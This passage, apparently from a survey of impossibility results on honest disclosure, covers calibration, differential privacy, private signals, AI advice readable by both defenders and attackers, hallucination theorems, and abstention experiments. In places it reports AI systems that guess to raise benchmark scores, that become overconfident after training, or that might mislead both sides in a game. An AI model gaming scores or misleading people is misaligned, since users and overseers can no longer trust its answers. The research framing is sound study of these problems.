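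The hedge protects the forecaster's score but makes his advice less useful. A reader who acts when the forecast is above 35% can expect to gain 45 over the 200 days from honest forecasts, because she acts only on the high days. If the forecaster hedges, she acts every day and can expect only 30. U-calibration does not register this loss, because she could also expect 30 from acting on the same forecast every day. A measure that limits every reader's regret can therefore give a forecaster a reason to withhold information that some readers could use.

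Qiao and Zhao propose a different decision-theoretic measure, the step calibration error. It is the largest difference, over all cutoffs, between the sum of the forecasts at or below the cutoff and the number of events on the days of those forecasts. In the example, the 100 forecasts of 40% add up to 40, but only about 20 events happen on those days, so the hedge produces an error of about 20. An honest forecaster's error is usually only a few events.

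Qiao and Zhao also average this measure over random subsets of the days to stop forecasters from cancelling earlier errors. When outcomes are independent, an honest forecaster's expected error is then at most a constant multiple of the lowest possible. For outcomes that depend on earlier ones, they assume a "smoothed" setting, where random noise affects each day's true probability and the forecaster sees the resulting probability before forecasting. If c is the size of the noise, the multiple grows only with the square root of log(1/c), apart from an additional term that grows much more slowly than the number of forecasts. Reducing the noise from 0.01 to 0.0001, for example, multiplies that square root by about 1.4.

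The noise prevents the true probabilities from converging on a single threshold. In the 1,000-day example, the shifts are smaller than a trillionth after 30 days, and real probabilities are unlikely to follow such a precise pattern. But noise does not solve the problem for U-calibration, because hedging doesn't depend on such precision. Qiao and Zhao find that, even with noise of a fixed size, an honest forecaster's total U-calibration error can grow with the cube root of the number of forecasts, while a hedger's is almost zero.

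## Can a public disclosure serve one audience without serving or exposing another?

The readers in the earlier examples wanted different things from the same report, but none of them lost anything because another reader saw it. Many public disclosures are different. Medical statistics that help researchers may tell an insurer something about a patient, and advice on protecting a building also reaches burglars. A sender who reports everything he knows may expose the people he describes, or help one reader harm another.

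### What a useful statistic reveals about one person

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that published statistics should not let anyone learn anything about an individual that they could not have learned without them. Dwork and Naor (2010) prove in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that no useful release can guarantee this.

Suppose people regard their exact height as private, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. Someone who knows only that the radio presenter Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman knows little about her height. Once they look up the average in the database, they know her exact height. Dwork points out in *Differential Privacy*, the 2006 paper that announced the theorem, that this happens whether or not Gross is in the database.

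The theorem assumes that the release is useful, meaning readers can learn answers from it that they could not have predicted. It also allows an adversary to have any outside knowledge, including a hint from someone who has seen the data. Under these assumptions, for every method of release there is a hint that is nearly worthless alone but almost always exposes a secret when the adversary combines it with the release.

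The proof uses the published answers as the key to a code. Suppose a hospital will publish its number of patients with some disease, and the number is equally likely to be odd or even whether or not Anna has the disease. Someone who knows the number and whether Anna is ill tells an insurer either "Anna is ill if the number is odd, and well if it is even" or the reverse, whichever is true. The hint alone tells the insurer nothing about Anna's health, because each version is equally likely whether she is ill or well. Once the hospital publishes the number, the insurer can work out whether Anna has the disease.

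Longer secrets need longer keys, and in the simplest version of the proof, the answers must contain a little over three times as many unpredictable bits as the secret. The hint about Anna would fail if the hospital slightly altered its number, but Dwork and Naor use error-correcting codes to build hints that still work as long as the published answers are close to the truth.

Dwork and Naor argue that any promise about privacy must account for what readers already know. They concede that their adversary is "arguably contrived", and they don't conclude that statisticians should give up protecting privacy. Encryption can meet a standard much like Dalenius's because the intended reader has a key and the eavesdropper does not. A public database has no key to separate legitimate users from people who would misuse it.

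### The promise that survives

Differential privacy replaces Dalenius's standard with a promise about taking part. Let K be a randomised method of release, and let D₁ and D₂ be any two databases that differ by one person's record. K gives ε-differential privacy if, for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S].

With ε = 0.1, adding or removing Anna's record makes any published result at most about 10.5% more likely. An insurer might still refuse her after reading the statistics, but it would have been almost as likely to refuse her if she had kept her record out. Gross's height is still exposed, because the average would hardly change without her.

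To keep this promise, the hospital can add random noise to each answer, in proportion to the most that one person could change it. One person changes a count of patients by at most 1, so for ε = 0.1 the noise has an average size of 10. That much noise barely matters in a count of 10,000 but makes a count of 12 useless. If the hospital published 100 counts and one person could affect all of them, each would need 100 times as much noise. A table that puts each person in exactly one cell needs no more noise per cell than a single count.

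The promise is weaker for groups. Ten relatives who all take part could together make a result exp(1), or about 2.7, times as likely as it would be without them. This is unavoidable because the statistics are meant to provide information about large groups.

### Keeping one fact secret

Sometimes the sender has to protect a particular fact, such as an applicant's race or health, while reporting on something else. *Private Private Information* (He, Sandomirskiy and Tamuz, 2021) studies how informative a report can be if it must be statistically independent of the protected fact. The sender can report everything if the subject of the report is unrelated to that fact. If the two are correlated, full disclosure of the subject reveals something about the protected fact.

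Suppose a credit agency knows which of 80 loan applicants will repay. Group A has 40 of the applicants, and group B has the other 40. Of the 40 who will repay, 30 are in group A, and of the 40 who won't, 30 are in group B. If the agency reported who will repay, a bank that didn't know an applicant's group could guess the group correctly three times in four.

The agency can prevent this by adding a third message. It tells the truth about the 20 applicants who go against the pattern and about a random third of the other 60, and calls the rest "uncertain".

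| Message | Group A | Group B | Share who repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Will repay" | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| "Uncertain" | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| "Will default" | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Every message now goes to equal numbers from each group, so it reveals nothing about an applicant's group. But the bank learns the truth about only 40 applicants, and its expected payoff rises by half as much as it would under full disclosure. More generally, if the example is otherwise the same but the protected fact matches the state with probability r ≥ ½, the best private report reveals the state with probability 2(1 − r), which is 20% at r = 0.9.

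Whether an applicant will repay is one bit of information. Knowing the group supplies 0.19 of a bit, but the bank loses half a bit when the group is hidden. In general, as He and colleagues prove, if the protected fact is informative about a two-valued state without fully revealing it, even the best private report always loses more information about the state than the protected fact contains.

They also prove that when the state has only two values, one private report is at least as good as any other for every reader. The agency can therefore keep the secret without favouring some decisions over others. The result fails with three values. Strack and Yang (2024) also find this in *Privacy-Preserving Signals*, where they characterise private reports for any number of states.

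A disclosure that serves one reader well can serve another poorly, as an example adapted from Strack and Yang's 2023 draft shows. Suppose members of group A score 0 or 1 on a test, members of group B score 1 or 2, and all four combinations are equally likely. The sender could report whether someone has the higher or lower score for his group. A reader who wants to estimate the score would then guess 1.5 or 0.5 and never be off by more than half a point. The sender could instead report only whether the score is 1. A reader looking for people who scored exactly 1 could then identify them perfectly, but the first reader couldn't tell 0 from 2. Neither report reveals anything about the group, and neither is a noisier version of the other.

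In Strack and Yang's basic construction, the report gives a person's rank within his own group. Ranks are spread evenly in every group, so a rank reveals nothing about which group the person belongs to. If readers care only about the average state after each message, this report is the best private one for all of them.

Independence is also a common standard of fairness for algorithms, where it is called statistical parity. The loan table meets this standard, but the agency vouches for all 10 members of group B who will repay and only 10 of the 30 in group A who will. The table therefore fails another standard, separation, which requires equal error rates among people with the same outcome. Strack and Yang note that, in general, no two of the three most common standards can be met at once.

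Outside knowledge undermines this kind of secrecy too. All 20 "uncertain" applicants in group A will repay and all 20 in group B will default, so a bank that knows an "uncertain" applicant's group can tell whether he will repay. A bank without that knowledge can lend to him and see whether he repays. If he does, he must be in group A. Without the report, his repayment would have made this only 75% likely.

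Xu and Zhao (2025), in *Privacy-Constrained Signals*, allow the sender to leak a limited amount about the secret. The sender first releases the permitted information while revealing as little as possible about anything else, then adds the most informative report that reveals nothing further about the secret. Suppose the law lets a bank become up to 60% sure of an applicant's group. The agency can first divide the applicants into two lists of 40, one 60% group A and the other 60% group B, and then report privately within each list. By choosing the lists well, it can tell the bank the truth about 50 applicants instead of 40. The framework also covers differential privacy, but Xu and Zhao have no general method for finding the best reports under every limit, and the method they do have can require a lot of computation.

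### Advice that an attacker can read

Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, study a sender who wants to help one reader defeat another. The readers are a defender and an attacker in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The sender is an AI system that can compute more than either player, and both can read its advice.

Suppose the defender can guard one of two sites. She loses 3 if an attack hits the first site unguarded, 1 if it hits the second unguarded, and nothing if it hits a guarded site. Her best strategy is to guard the first site three-quarters of the time, because her average loss is then 0.75 wherever the attacker goes. If the AI publishes this advice, the attacker can use it to find his own best strategy. When he attacks the first site with probability q, she loses 1 − q on average if she guards that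 site and 3q if she guards the other. These losses are equal at q = ¼, so she then loses 0.75 on average whichever site she guards.

Anyone could solve this game without advice, but in a game with thousands of options it is hard to find which ones belong in the best mixture. The attacker can see from the defender's strategy which of her options are worth using, and he can test his own options against it to see which of his are. In all but exceptional games the two lists are equally long, and he only has to solve a set of linear equations with exactly one solution.

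Mattsson and colleagues use this to prove that public advice cannot meet three requirements together:

- Maximal helpfulness: in every game, the defender gets enough information to compute her best strategy.
- Non-maximal harmfulness: in at least one game, the attacker does not get enough information to compute his.
- No situational awareness: the AI gives the same advice to both players, along with everything they need to interpret it.

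If the advice always helps the defender, an attacker who can read it can compute her best strategy and then his own. The proof assumes that he can solve every problem she can, as well as linear equations and problems of similar difficulty.

The theorem matters only if the attacker needs advice to find a best strategy. Mattsson and colleagues show that finding one without advice is as hard as any problem in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. Solving linear equations is in a class called DET, whose problems can be split among many processors and solved very quickly. Computer scientists believe that some problems in P cannot be split up this way, but nobody has proved it. If they are wrong, the attacker can find his best strategy alone, and the requirements conflict regardless of advice.

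If the attacker does need help, the AI can meet any two of the three requirements by giving up the other. It can tell only the defender, which gives up the third requirement, publish her strategy, which gives up the second, or say nothing, which gives up the first.

A second theorem depends on a different and better-known conjecture, that some problems cannot be solved quickly even though their solutions can be checked quickly (P ≠ NP). The defender must divide resources of various strengths between two targets, and her best strategy depends on whether she can split them into two groups of exactly equal total strength. No fast method is known for determining this in general. But if the AI publishes her strategy, the attacker can see whether it includes an equal split. If it does, he should attack the first target two-thirds of the time, and otherwise half the time.

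These theorems measure what the attacker learns, not what the defender loses. A defender who guards the first site three-quarters of the time loses 0.75 on average even if the attacker has read the advice. The attacker gains a guarantee too, which he can also use against defenders who never saw the advice or didn't follow it. So the result is more worrying for advice that reaches many attackers and few defenders than for advice that every defender will use.

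### Publishing only what helps one side

The AI may instead know facts that the players don't. In one of Mattsson and colleagues' games, a treasure is equally likely to be in either of two places, and the defender and attacker each search one. A player who finds it alone gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both find it or both miss it, they get ½ each. Without advice, each expects ½. If the AI privately tells the defender where the treasure is, she always finds it and the attacker finds it half the time, so she expects ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾. If it tells both of them, they both find it and she gets ½ again. No public message can help her, because the attacker hears it too and can use it equally well.

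Another game has four equally likely states. In states A and B only the defender's choice matters, and she wins if she knows which of the two it is. In C and D only the attacker's choice matters, and he wins if he knows which. A player who doesn't know wins half the time. The table gives the defender's average payoff when a win is worth 1.

| Public policy | In A or B | In C or D | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
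| Say nothing | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Reveal the state | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Reveal only A and B | 1 | ½ | ¾ |

Partial disclosure gives the defender as much as she could get from private advice, and the attacker gains nothing from reading it. Everything the AI says is true, but it withholds some information and deliberately favors the defender's aims over the attacker's. The AI doesn't need to commit to this policy in advance, because it would still choose the same message after seeing the state.

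Public information can help the defender without helping the attacker only if the facts useful to each can be separated. Even when they can, finding the best policy may be impractical. *Honest signaling in zero-sum games is hard; and lying is even harder!* (2015) proves, under a common assumption in complexity theory, that the time needed to find even an approximately best public policy in zero-sum games grows faster than any fixed power of the game's size.

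### When a well-meaning adviser does harm

An informed adviser who wants only to help the defender can leave her worse off, because the attacker knows about the adviser and changes his plans. Mattsson and colleagues give two non-zero-sum examples. In the first, the adviser can speak to the defender privately. The defender can guess which of two equally likely states has occurred or decline to guess, while the attacker chooses L or R. Each cell gives the defender's payoff, then the attacker's.

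| Defender | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses correctly | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Declines | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Guesses wrongly | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without an adviser, a guess is too risky, so she declines. The attacker then prefers R, and her payoff is 3. An adviser who knows the state will always tell her what it is, since whatever the attacker does, she is better off guessing correctly than declining. The attacker expects this and switches to L, which lowers her payoff to 2. Keeping the message secret doesn't protect her, because the attacker only needs to know that she will receive it.

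In the second example, the adviser speaks publicly and can prove what he says. The defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker can't tell which, so his best choice is a minor attack, which leaves her with a payoff of 2. If the adviser proves that she is strong, the attacker stays away and she gets 3. But the adviser would always prove this if he could, so the attacker takes silence to mean that she is weak and launches a major attack, which leaves her with −10. Her average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5.

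The unravelling argument also applies here, but buyers in the certificate market used what they learned from silence to pay a fair price, whereas the attacker uses it to do damage.

In both games, the defender would get her original payoff back if the adviser could commit to saying nothing. His promise would have to be enforceable, because once he knows the state he has good reason to break it for her sake. The lack of commitment hurts the defender here, whereas the earlier adviser with a fee used commitment to benefit himself at his patient's expense.

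### AI systems that cannot tell who is asking

A chatbot that gives the same answer to everyone who sends the same request is in the same position as the public adviser. If an attacker can easily work out his best plan from the defender's, better wording will not let the chatbot fully help every defender without also informing attackers. Its developer must give up some helpfulness, accept some harm, or find out more about who is asking.

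Mattsson and colleagues describe several ways to find out more about users. Developers can vet them, as AI companies already do when they first release their most capable models only to approved organisations. A system can ask follow-up questions, look at a user's history or encrypt its answer so that only a known defender can read it. But an attacker may behave well for a while or invent the right answers, so these methods work only if the system can check what people tell it or if pretending is more trouble for the attacker than the advice is worth. They also require honest users to give up some privacy.

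A developer could instead make the advice less precise for everyone. This would make it less useful to honest users, and Mattsson and colleagues expect commercial pressure against it. Their theorem concerns only whether each player can compute a best strategy at all, so it doesn't show how much precision a developer would have to give up to reduce harm by a given amount.

They also acknowledge that the model is far from real systems. It assumes one adviser with unlimited abilities, two players who meet once, and, in the games about hidden facts, players who share a prior. They chose zero-sum games because help and harm have precise meanings there, not because most real conflicts are zero-sum. Real attackers might query a system more often than defenders do, and a system that knew how common attackers were would already have some awareness of its audience. Over repeated encounters, an AI might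 help the defender more by misleading both sides, so a developer who also wants it to be truthful faces a trade-off that these theorems don't address.

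## Do these theorems limit what an AI system can say about its uncertainty?

A chatbot that can't tell who is asking may have to withhold some of what it knows. People more often complain that chatbots assert things they don't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations, and some have proved theorems that seem to show they are unavoidable. If hallucinations were unavoidable, no language model could be truthful about what it doesn't know.

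### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) contains the first of these theorems. It treats a language model as a probability distribution over documents. The model learns from a sample of error-free documents with at most one fact each, then generates new documents without a prompt. The facts are arbitrary, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday, so the training data don't indicate whether an unseen claim is true.

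In this setting, a model is calibrated if, for every probability z, the claims that it generates with about that probability appear on average in about a fraction z of naturally occurring documents.

Suppose 80% of documents repeat well-known facts, and each of the other 20% reports what someone ate for lunch. There are a billion true lunch reports, all equally likely to appear, and a million plausible false ones for each true one. A million training documents would include about 200,000 lunch reports, almost all of them appearing only once. A model that only copied its training documents would never state a falsehood, but it would be badly calibrated. It would produce each of those reports about once in a million documents, whereas each appears in new text only once in five billion documents.

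A calibrated model can't produce extra well-known facts in place of claims about lunches, because it would then produce those facts too often. About 20% of its output has to be about lunches. Because it can't distinguish unseen true claims about lunches from false ones, it spreads that 20% over all of them, and nearly every claim it makes about a lunch is false.

In practice, nobody knows how much of future text will state facts that the training data lack. Alan Turing found that the share of a sample made up of items that appear exactly once is a good estimate. Kalai and Vempala use it to prove that, with probability of at least 99%,

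hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents. This simple form assumes that unseen claims are, on average, equally likely to be true. For a perfectly calibrated model in the example, the bound is about 19%.

The theorem doesn't apply to facts that recur, such as the capitals of countries, or to facts that follow from rules, such as sums. Most publications are mentioned several times online, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent references, although it may do so for other reasons. *Innovation* (2026) notes that the framework defines a fact as a statement that the source of the training documents could produce. Under that definition, a model that learned from Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it stated a truth that Wikipedia omits.

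### Prompts and "I don't know"

People usually ask chatbots questions, and a chatbot can decline to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) extend the theorem to cover both the questions and the option to decline. They do this by showing that generating only valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, is the peer-reviewed version of the 2025 paper.

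Suppose there are V valid statements and E errors. A test presents the model with valid statements from ordinary text half the time and random errors the other half. The model accepts a statement if it would generate it with a probability above 1/E. Each random error makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model generates every error it accepts at least twice as often as that. Rejecting valid statements also leads to errors. A calibrated model gives the statements it rejects as much total probability as ordinary text does, and the valid ones among them can account for at most V/E of it. The rest must go to errors. Together these give

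error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the test it gets wrong) − V/E − δ,

where δ is the difference between how often the model and ordinary text produce statements that the model accepts.

For arbitrary facts, the bound becomes the share of training examples whose question is answered only once in the training data, minus δ and correction terms. Suppose this share is 20% for birthdays, each of which has 364 wrong alternatives. With 100 million training examples, the corrections total 2 percentage points, so a calibrated model gives a wrong date at least 18% of the time. With a million examples, they total 12 points and the bound falls to 8%. Kalai and colleagues give an efficient method that produces a calibrated model with an error rate of about 20%, so the bound is nearly as high as it could be.

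Adding honest examples of "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem, because a model that imitates text learns to say "I don't know" as often as writers do, and writers who publish a birthday usually know the date.

### Two meanings of calibration

A model can avoid these errors by no longer matching ordinary text. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. If its database held 80% of the birthdays in the example and it declined to answer the rest, its δ would be at least 0.18.

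This is miscalibration only in the theorem's sense. A system that is certain of its answers and always right is perfectly calibrated by the usual standard for forecasters, even if it says "I don't know" more often than people do in writing. The theorem therefore shows that truthfulness conflicts with imitating text, and none of the four requirements on a disclosure policy involves imitation.

The conflict matters because successful pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, tends to remove one kind of miscalibration. If the model gave some large group of statements too much total probability, scaling that group down would improve its predictions. Post-training then rewards other qualities and can move the model away from imitating its training text. Kalai and Vempala cite GPT-4, whose calibration on a multiple-choice test worsened after reinforcement learning, and warn against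 concluding that hallucination is inevitable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, likewise calls hallucinations avoidable because models can abstain, even though some questions will always be unanswerable.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist, even if post-training can remove them, because the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or "I don't know", so a model with a 1 in 365 chance of guessing a birthday scores higher on average by guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded this way. The tenth gave some credit for expressing uncertainty, but possibly less than for an answer with errors in it.

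Suppose instead that a correct answer scores 1, an error scores −L, and "I don't know" scores 0. Someone who thinks his answer is right with probability p expects to score p − (1 − p)L by giving it, so he should answer if p is above L/(1 + L).

| Penalty for an error | Answer if confidence is above | Expected score of a 60% guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 |
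| 9 | 90% | −3.00 |

This scoring is closely related to Brier's rule. If each score is divided by 1 + L, a correct answer at threshold t earns 1 − t and an error loses t. When a test poses the same question at every threshold from 0 to 1, someone who answers at thresholds up to r scores r − r²/2 if they are right and −r²/2 if they are wrong. With true confidence p, their expected score is pr − r²/2, which is highest at r = p.

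Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, because errors harm some users more than others. In 2026 they tested this on 4,326 factual questions with four frontier models from late 2025. They also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. When the question didn't mention scoring, the safeguard cut GPT-5's errors from about 44% of questions to 14% but also lowered its accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero.

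The models also abstained more often when the stated penalty was higher, but not nearly enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored lower at penalties of 3 and 9 than they would have by abstaining on every question.

### Karpowicz's theorems

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, looks for a conflict inside the model, in the way it combines what its parts know. He treats components such as attention heads, which pick out relevant parts of the text, as competitors to shape the answer. He wants the process to meet four requirements:

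- Truthful reporting: components report what they know.
- Conservation: the answer carries no more confidence than the components supplied.
- Participation: every component with relevant knowledge contributes.
- Optimality: the answer is the best that the available knowledge supports.

Karpowicz proves that these can conflict in three settings. In each, he specifies what every component pays or receives, and the conflict shows up as payments and receipts that don't balance.

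| Setting | What the account records | What switches the conflict on |
|---|---|---|
| Auction | Payments by and to the components | All sources hold a relevant fact and compete to assert it |
| Probability forecasts | The loss on each forecast | Two components disagree about the probability of what actually occurs |
| Transformer, the usual design of a language model | The logarithmic loss of each channel | Nothing further: the gap is always positive |

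An ordinary auction shows why the first account may not balance. If the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, everyone does best to bid what the item is worth to them, so it goes to whoever values it most. But the payment has to leave the group, because sharing it among the bidders could give them a reason to bid differently. If only one person wants the item, the price is zero and nothing is left over. Karpowicz relies on Green and Laffont's general theorem of this kind. But real components don't receive payments, so a surplus in the account needn't appear in the model's answer.

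The second setting uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of differing forecasts has a lower loss than those forecasts have on average. Suppose one component gives the next word a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2. Their logarithmic losses average 0.92, but the averaged forecast of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. If both had given 0.5, the two losses would be equal.

In the transformer, the channels' scores for each possible word are added together before the model converts them into probabilities. Suppose there are two channels and two possible words, and neither channel favours either word. Each channel gives both words a probability of ½, with a loss of 0.69, so their losses add up to 1.39. The combined forecast is also ½, with a loss of 0.69. This leaves a gap of 0.69 between the summed losses and the combined loss, even though the model favours neither word. Counting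 the two channels as one removes the gap. Karpowicz acknowledges that the size of the gap depends on how one divides the model into channels, and that under a different accounting rule the conflict would again need a switch.

He also says the theorems don't show that any answer is false, since an answer can have excess confidence, as he defines it, and still be correct. They don't show that every model must fail, or that models must fail on every question, and he leaves open whether the three settings describe one mechanism.

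Karpowicz's opening example suggests that the conflict is often mild. A model has information that two countries were in talks and that one of them wanted a trade agreement, but it has none about the outcome. It could reply that the countries were negotiating a trade agreement and that it doesn't know how the talks ended. Karpowicz grants that this reply is truthful and uses the available knowledge, but he objects that users may find it less satisfying than an invented outcome and that training favours complete stories. This problem comes from what training rewards, and it would exist even without the impossibility result.

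### Whether models abstain as instructed

Kalai and colleagues' proposal works only if models can follow a stated threshold. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from three stages of post-training. He asked them short factual questions and told them to abstain if their chance of being right was below a threshold. On half the questions he also varied the format, sometimes adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

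At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% had little effect, lowering abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and 5.5 points without it. Someone who measured only how often the models abstained might have concluded that they were following the rule.

Moon also gave the models the probability that their answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.04. Some larger models did better. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, but raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased its abstention on its own answers by only 3.4 points.

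*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) got a stronger response with a fuller prompt, which asks for the model's confidence, announces payoffs and lists principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. On questions about obscure facts, GPT-5 mini went from answering 97% to answering 56%, and the share of wrong answers among those it gave fell from 53% to 36%. *I-CALM* also made the model guess the answers it had withheld, to see whether it had abstained on the right questions. It had withheld 64% of its wrong answers and given 81% of its right ones. When told only to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered just 29% of the questions and gave fewer than half of its right answers.

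Even with the fuller prompt, GPT-5 mini did not follow the payoffs exactly. A correct answer scored 1, an error −1 and an abstention 0.4, so answering had the higher expected score only if the chance of being right was above 70%. A model that estimated its chances accurately and answered only above that threshold would be wrong on fewer than 30% of the questions it answered, but GPT-5 mini was wrong on 36%. Keeping the same number of answers, but choosing those with the highest stated confidence, would have lowered the error rate slightly, to 32%.

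Another approach is to have a separate selector, rather than the answering model, decide which answers to show. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a selector for Qwen3-14B's answers and compared it with a filter based on the model's own assessment of each answer. Across thresholds of 65% and 85%, the selector showed answers to 31% of trivia questions, compared with 20% for the filter, and 14.5% of the answers it showed were wrong, compared with 23% for the filter. An AI-assisted human review found that the automatic grader had wrongly rejected 40 of 150 sampled responses, but correcting these hardly changed the selector's advantage.

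On a second set of questions, NQ-Open, the selector still beat the filter on average but scored slightly worse than always abstaining. Moon found a similar weakness in a threshold applied outside the model. The threshold worked well at 50% when he calibrated it on the questions he was testing, but when he calibrated it on one set and used it on a harder one, it did worse at 75% than declining every question.

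### Conflict, incentive or error

A bad report of uncertainty can have three causes. The requirements on the report may conflict, as in an impossibility theorem. Training may have rewarded the wrong behaviour. Or the system may misestimate how reliable its answers are or misapply the reporting rule.

A system at the limit of a trade-off between answering often and being right can reduce its errors only by answering less. Terven and colleagues' selector used the same candidate answers as the filter, yet it answered more questions with fewer errors among its answers. The filter was therefore not at that limit.

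Direct evidence shows that incentives matter. In an earlier experiment, Terven and colleagues trained some models with a reward only for correct answers and others with a reward that also penalised errors. They scored both groups at thresholds of 60% and 80%, where always abstaining earns zero. On trivia questions, Qwen3-14B averaged about −0.13 with the first reward and 0.03 with the second. Moon also found that overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by 9 percentage points, with almost no change in accuracy, after models were trained on the preferences of people or other models. This happened in all four model families, although he compared existing versions rather than running the training himself.

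Better incentives are not enough, however. In their main experiment, Terven and colleagues varied how the model learned from a reward with penalties, and none of the changes reliably improved the results. One difficulty is that this kind of training compares several responses to the same question. If all of them are attempts to answer, a higher penalty threshold lowers every score by the same amount, so the model learns nothing from the increase about when to abstain.

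Some of the models Moon tested also made plain errors. A system that answers a question at a threshold of 90% should also answer it at 50%, but these models answered some questions at 90% and declined them at 50%. Neither Kalai and Vempala's theorem nor Karpowicz's requires this. The evidence therefore points mainly to incentives and error. The pretraining theorem explains why the first stage of training leaves so much to correct.

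One theorem still applies to a model that either answers or says "I don't know". Such a model has only two messages to cover many levels of confidence, so no cutoff between them suits every user. A user can avoid this problem by stating how confident the model must be before it answers. The model can also avoid it by giving its probability of being correct, if that probability is reliable.

### Whether there is a belief to report

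The theorems about strategic advisers assume more than most of these experiments found. They assume that the agent that believed 0.6 but reported 0.7 to win approval had a belief that stayed the same when the approval rule changed, and a stable preference between approval and accuracy.

Moon tested the first assumption by posing the same questions at five thresholds. If a model's beliefs don't depend on the threshold, it can never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. Such reversals occurred on 1% to 40% of questions, depending on the model, and on 13.5% on average. The threshold may have changed what the model believed, or its decisions may have been partly noise. Either would be a problem for a theorem that assumes a fixed p. With the "I abstain" line, reversals were much rarer, largely because the models declined almost everything.

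The second assumption also fits these small models poorly, since they barely responded to the stakes. The frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested responded in the right direction, so more capable systems may come closer to the theorems' assumptions. Zong and colleagues use payoffs in their prompts but do not claim that language models literally maximise expected utility.

A developer can have a stable objective even if the model does not. A developer who keeps whichever version scores highest will tend to select models that guess when guessing improves the score, even if none of them calculated the benefit. Theorems about scoring rules can therefore help developers choose what to reward in training, but they are a poor guide to how a particular model will respond to a rule in its prompt. Moon trained one model to abstain according to stated thresholds, and at a threshold of 75% it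 answered only 1% of questions. When he added "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered at least 93%.

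## Can an AI system's reasoning be disclosed completely, faithfully and briefly?

An AI system can state its confidence in a few characters, but the reasons behind its answer may take far longer to state. Revealing everything met all four requirements in the simple setting partly because the sender could describe the state briefly enough for the receiver to take it in. Developers who publish a language model's weights disclose everything that determines its answers, but the weights are too long for anyone to read in practice. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) estimates that a small model with 7 billion parameters takes up 56 billion bits, and that a person reading English day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year. Reading the weights would therefore take about 14 years.

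A readable explanation has to be much shorter than the reasoning it explains. Theorems limit what explanations can achieve by scoring each input or describing a whole model. The evidence about reasoning that models write out themselves comes from experiments.

### Scores for each input

A feature attribution gives each input to a model a number that is meant to show how much it contributed to the output. Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant a 50% chance of approval. Additive completeness requires the contributions to add up to the difference between this output and a baseline:

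Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E f(X),

where f is the model, x the applicant, φⱼ the score of input j, and E f(X) the average output over some set of baseline cases. If the baseline average is 30%, the scores must add up to 20 percentage points.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers methods that are also linear. If a model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, a linear method scores each input as if that input's function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most widely used methods, have both properties. SHAP averages how much the output changes as inputs are revealed in different orders. Integrated Gradients adds up the slope of the output along a straight path from the baseline to the applicant.

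Users often want to know something else, such as whether a higher income would help. Suppose income is the only input, the applicant earns 40,000, and the baseline is one person who earns 20,000. The table gives the chance of approval under three possible models, each of which is linear between the points shown.

| Model | 20,000 (baseline) | 35,000 | 40,000 (applicant) | 45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
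| Rising | 30% | 45% | 50% | 55% |
| Falling | 30% | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Flat | 30% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Income scores +20 points in all three models, because additive completeness requires it. Yet a raise would help the applicant under the first model, hurt her under the second and make no difference under the third. A score of zero is just as ambiguous. If the first model gave the baseline person a 50% chance instead of 30%, income would score zero for the applicant, although a raise would still help her. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied clinical trials and took scores near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival.

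### Why no rule for reading the scores helps

Suppose a user wants to tell apart two kinds of model behaviour near the applicant, such as rising and falling, and may use any rule that turns scores into a verdict. Bilodeau and colleagues consider the rule's lowest chance of being right among models that rise and its lowest chance among models that fall. They prove that these two chances cannot add up to more than 100%, which is the total for a coin toss.

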